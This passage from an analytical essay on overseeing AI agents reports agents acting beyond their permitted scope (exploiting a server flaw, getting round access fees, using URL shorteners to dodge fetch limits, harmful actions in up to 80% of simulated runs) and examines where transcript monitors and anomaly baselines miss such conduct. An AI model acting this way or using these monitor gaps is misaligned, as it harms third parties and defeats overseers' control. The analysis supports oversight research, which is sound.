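| Ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw | Ordinary web requests | Probably not, unless the log includes their contents |
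| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | One form submission | Only if sensitive recipients have their own category |
| Worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data | Requests to a site it was already using | Probably not |
| Used URL shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool | Requests to an unfamiliar kind of site | Probably, unless many runs did the same |

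The last category is the most promising for a coarse baseline, because a normal run would rarely need a URL shortener. The operator of one such service also contacted Anthropic in that case.

Rijo points out that Anthropic does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs with such behavior, so outsiders cannot calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Anthropic says its new monitoring software blocked every case in the report, but it has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that the software works reliably.

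### Tens of millions of coding runs at OpenAI

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a language model that reads their transcripts. In March 2026, the company described the first five months of this monitoring, which covered tens of millions of trajectories. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because employees were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

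OpenAI's monitor raised a thousand alerts in five months, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to read. If there were 20 million trajectories, it flagged one in 20,000. Over the same 20 million, the credential-read alarm set at eight reads would have flagged about 80,000 normal runs, or more than 500 a day, even if all the assumptions behind it held. A baseline that coarse could not have replaced the monitor, but it might have helped people decide which transcripts to read first.

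The low number of alerts does not show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI's one piece of evidence on this is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as further incidents. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were ten independent reports, catching them all would show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 74% of such cases. With 100 reports, the figure would be 97%.

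Both figures apply only to the kinds of behavior that employees notice and report. An employee would probably notice an agent that deleted the wrong files, but might not notice one that quietly did poor work. If the monitor missed the same cases, comparing it with employees' reports would not reveal those misses.

The absence of highest-level alerts also doesn't show that serious misalignment is rare. If 20 million independent trajectories produced no such alert, the overseer could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 6.7 million would trigger one. But this only bounds how often the monitor raises the alert, and serious misalignment could be much more common. The problem is more basic for agents that adapt to being watched. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite assessment can rule out an adversary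 that leaves the system's behavior looking normal until approval and interferes only afterward.

OpenAI's monitor checked the trajectories after the agent had acted. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a faster version could eventually check actions before the agent takes them. In the break-ins and the police tip, an earlier check would have made more difference than a more accurate check months later.

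### Misconduct that is too common to be unusual

The UK AI Security Institute ran a different cybersecurity test on Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and that these actions affected real people and organizations. Because internet access was allowed, a successful connection to a public address was not suspicious in itself, and the overseer would have needed to know which targets the agent was allowed to approach.

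A baseline fitted to such runs would have treated much of the misconduct as normal. If 21% of the recorded runs are deviant and the overseer sets the alarm to flag 0.5% of all recorded runs, the alarm can catch at most about 2.4% of similar deviant runs. Collecting more runs of the same kind would not help, because they would contain the same misconduct.

The problem is worse when most runs are deviant. Anthropic built a simulated version of its own Mythos 5 incident, in which the model could complete the task only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Under a baseline fitted to those runs, the harmful choice has a surprisal of 0.22 nats, compared with 1.61 nats for holding back. An alarm for high surprisal would therefore flag the runs in which the agent behaved well.

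A newer model would be a somewhat better reference, but still a flawed one. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 engaged in these behaviors in roughly 30% of runs. That figure is hard to interpret, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Still, an overseer who used either model as the reference policy would be accepting behavior that no overseer had approved.

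Records from before a model's release might not have helped either. Anthropic's earlier tests included no cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. A baseline built from those tests would have contained no examples of how Mythos 5 behaves in that situation.

An overseer can also find common misconduct easily by reading runs at random. If 21% of runs are deviant, reading 13 gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one deviant run. If 80% are deviant, two runs are enough. Finding rare misconduct this way would take far too many runs, so random reading is useful mainly for common misconduct, where anomaly detection fails. It works only if the reader recognizes the misconduct, which in these tests means checking each target against what the overseer has authorized.
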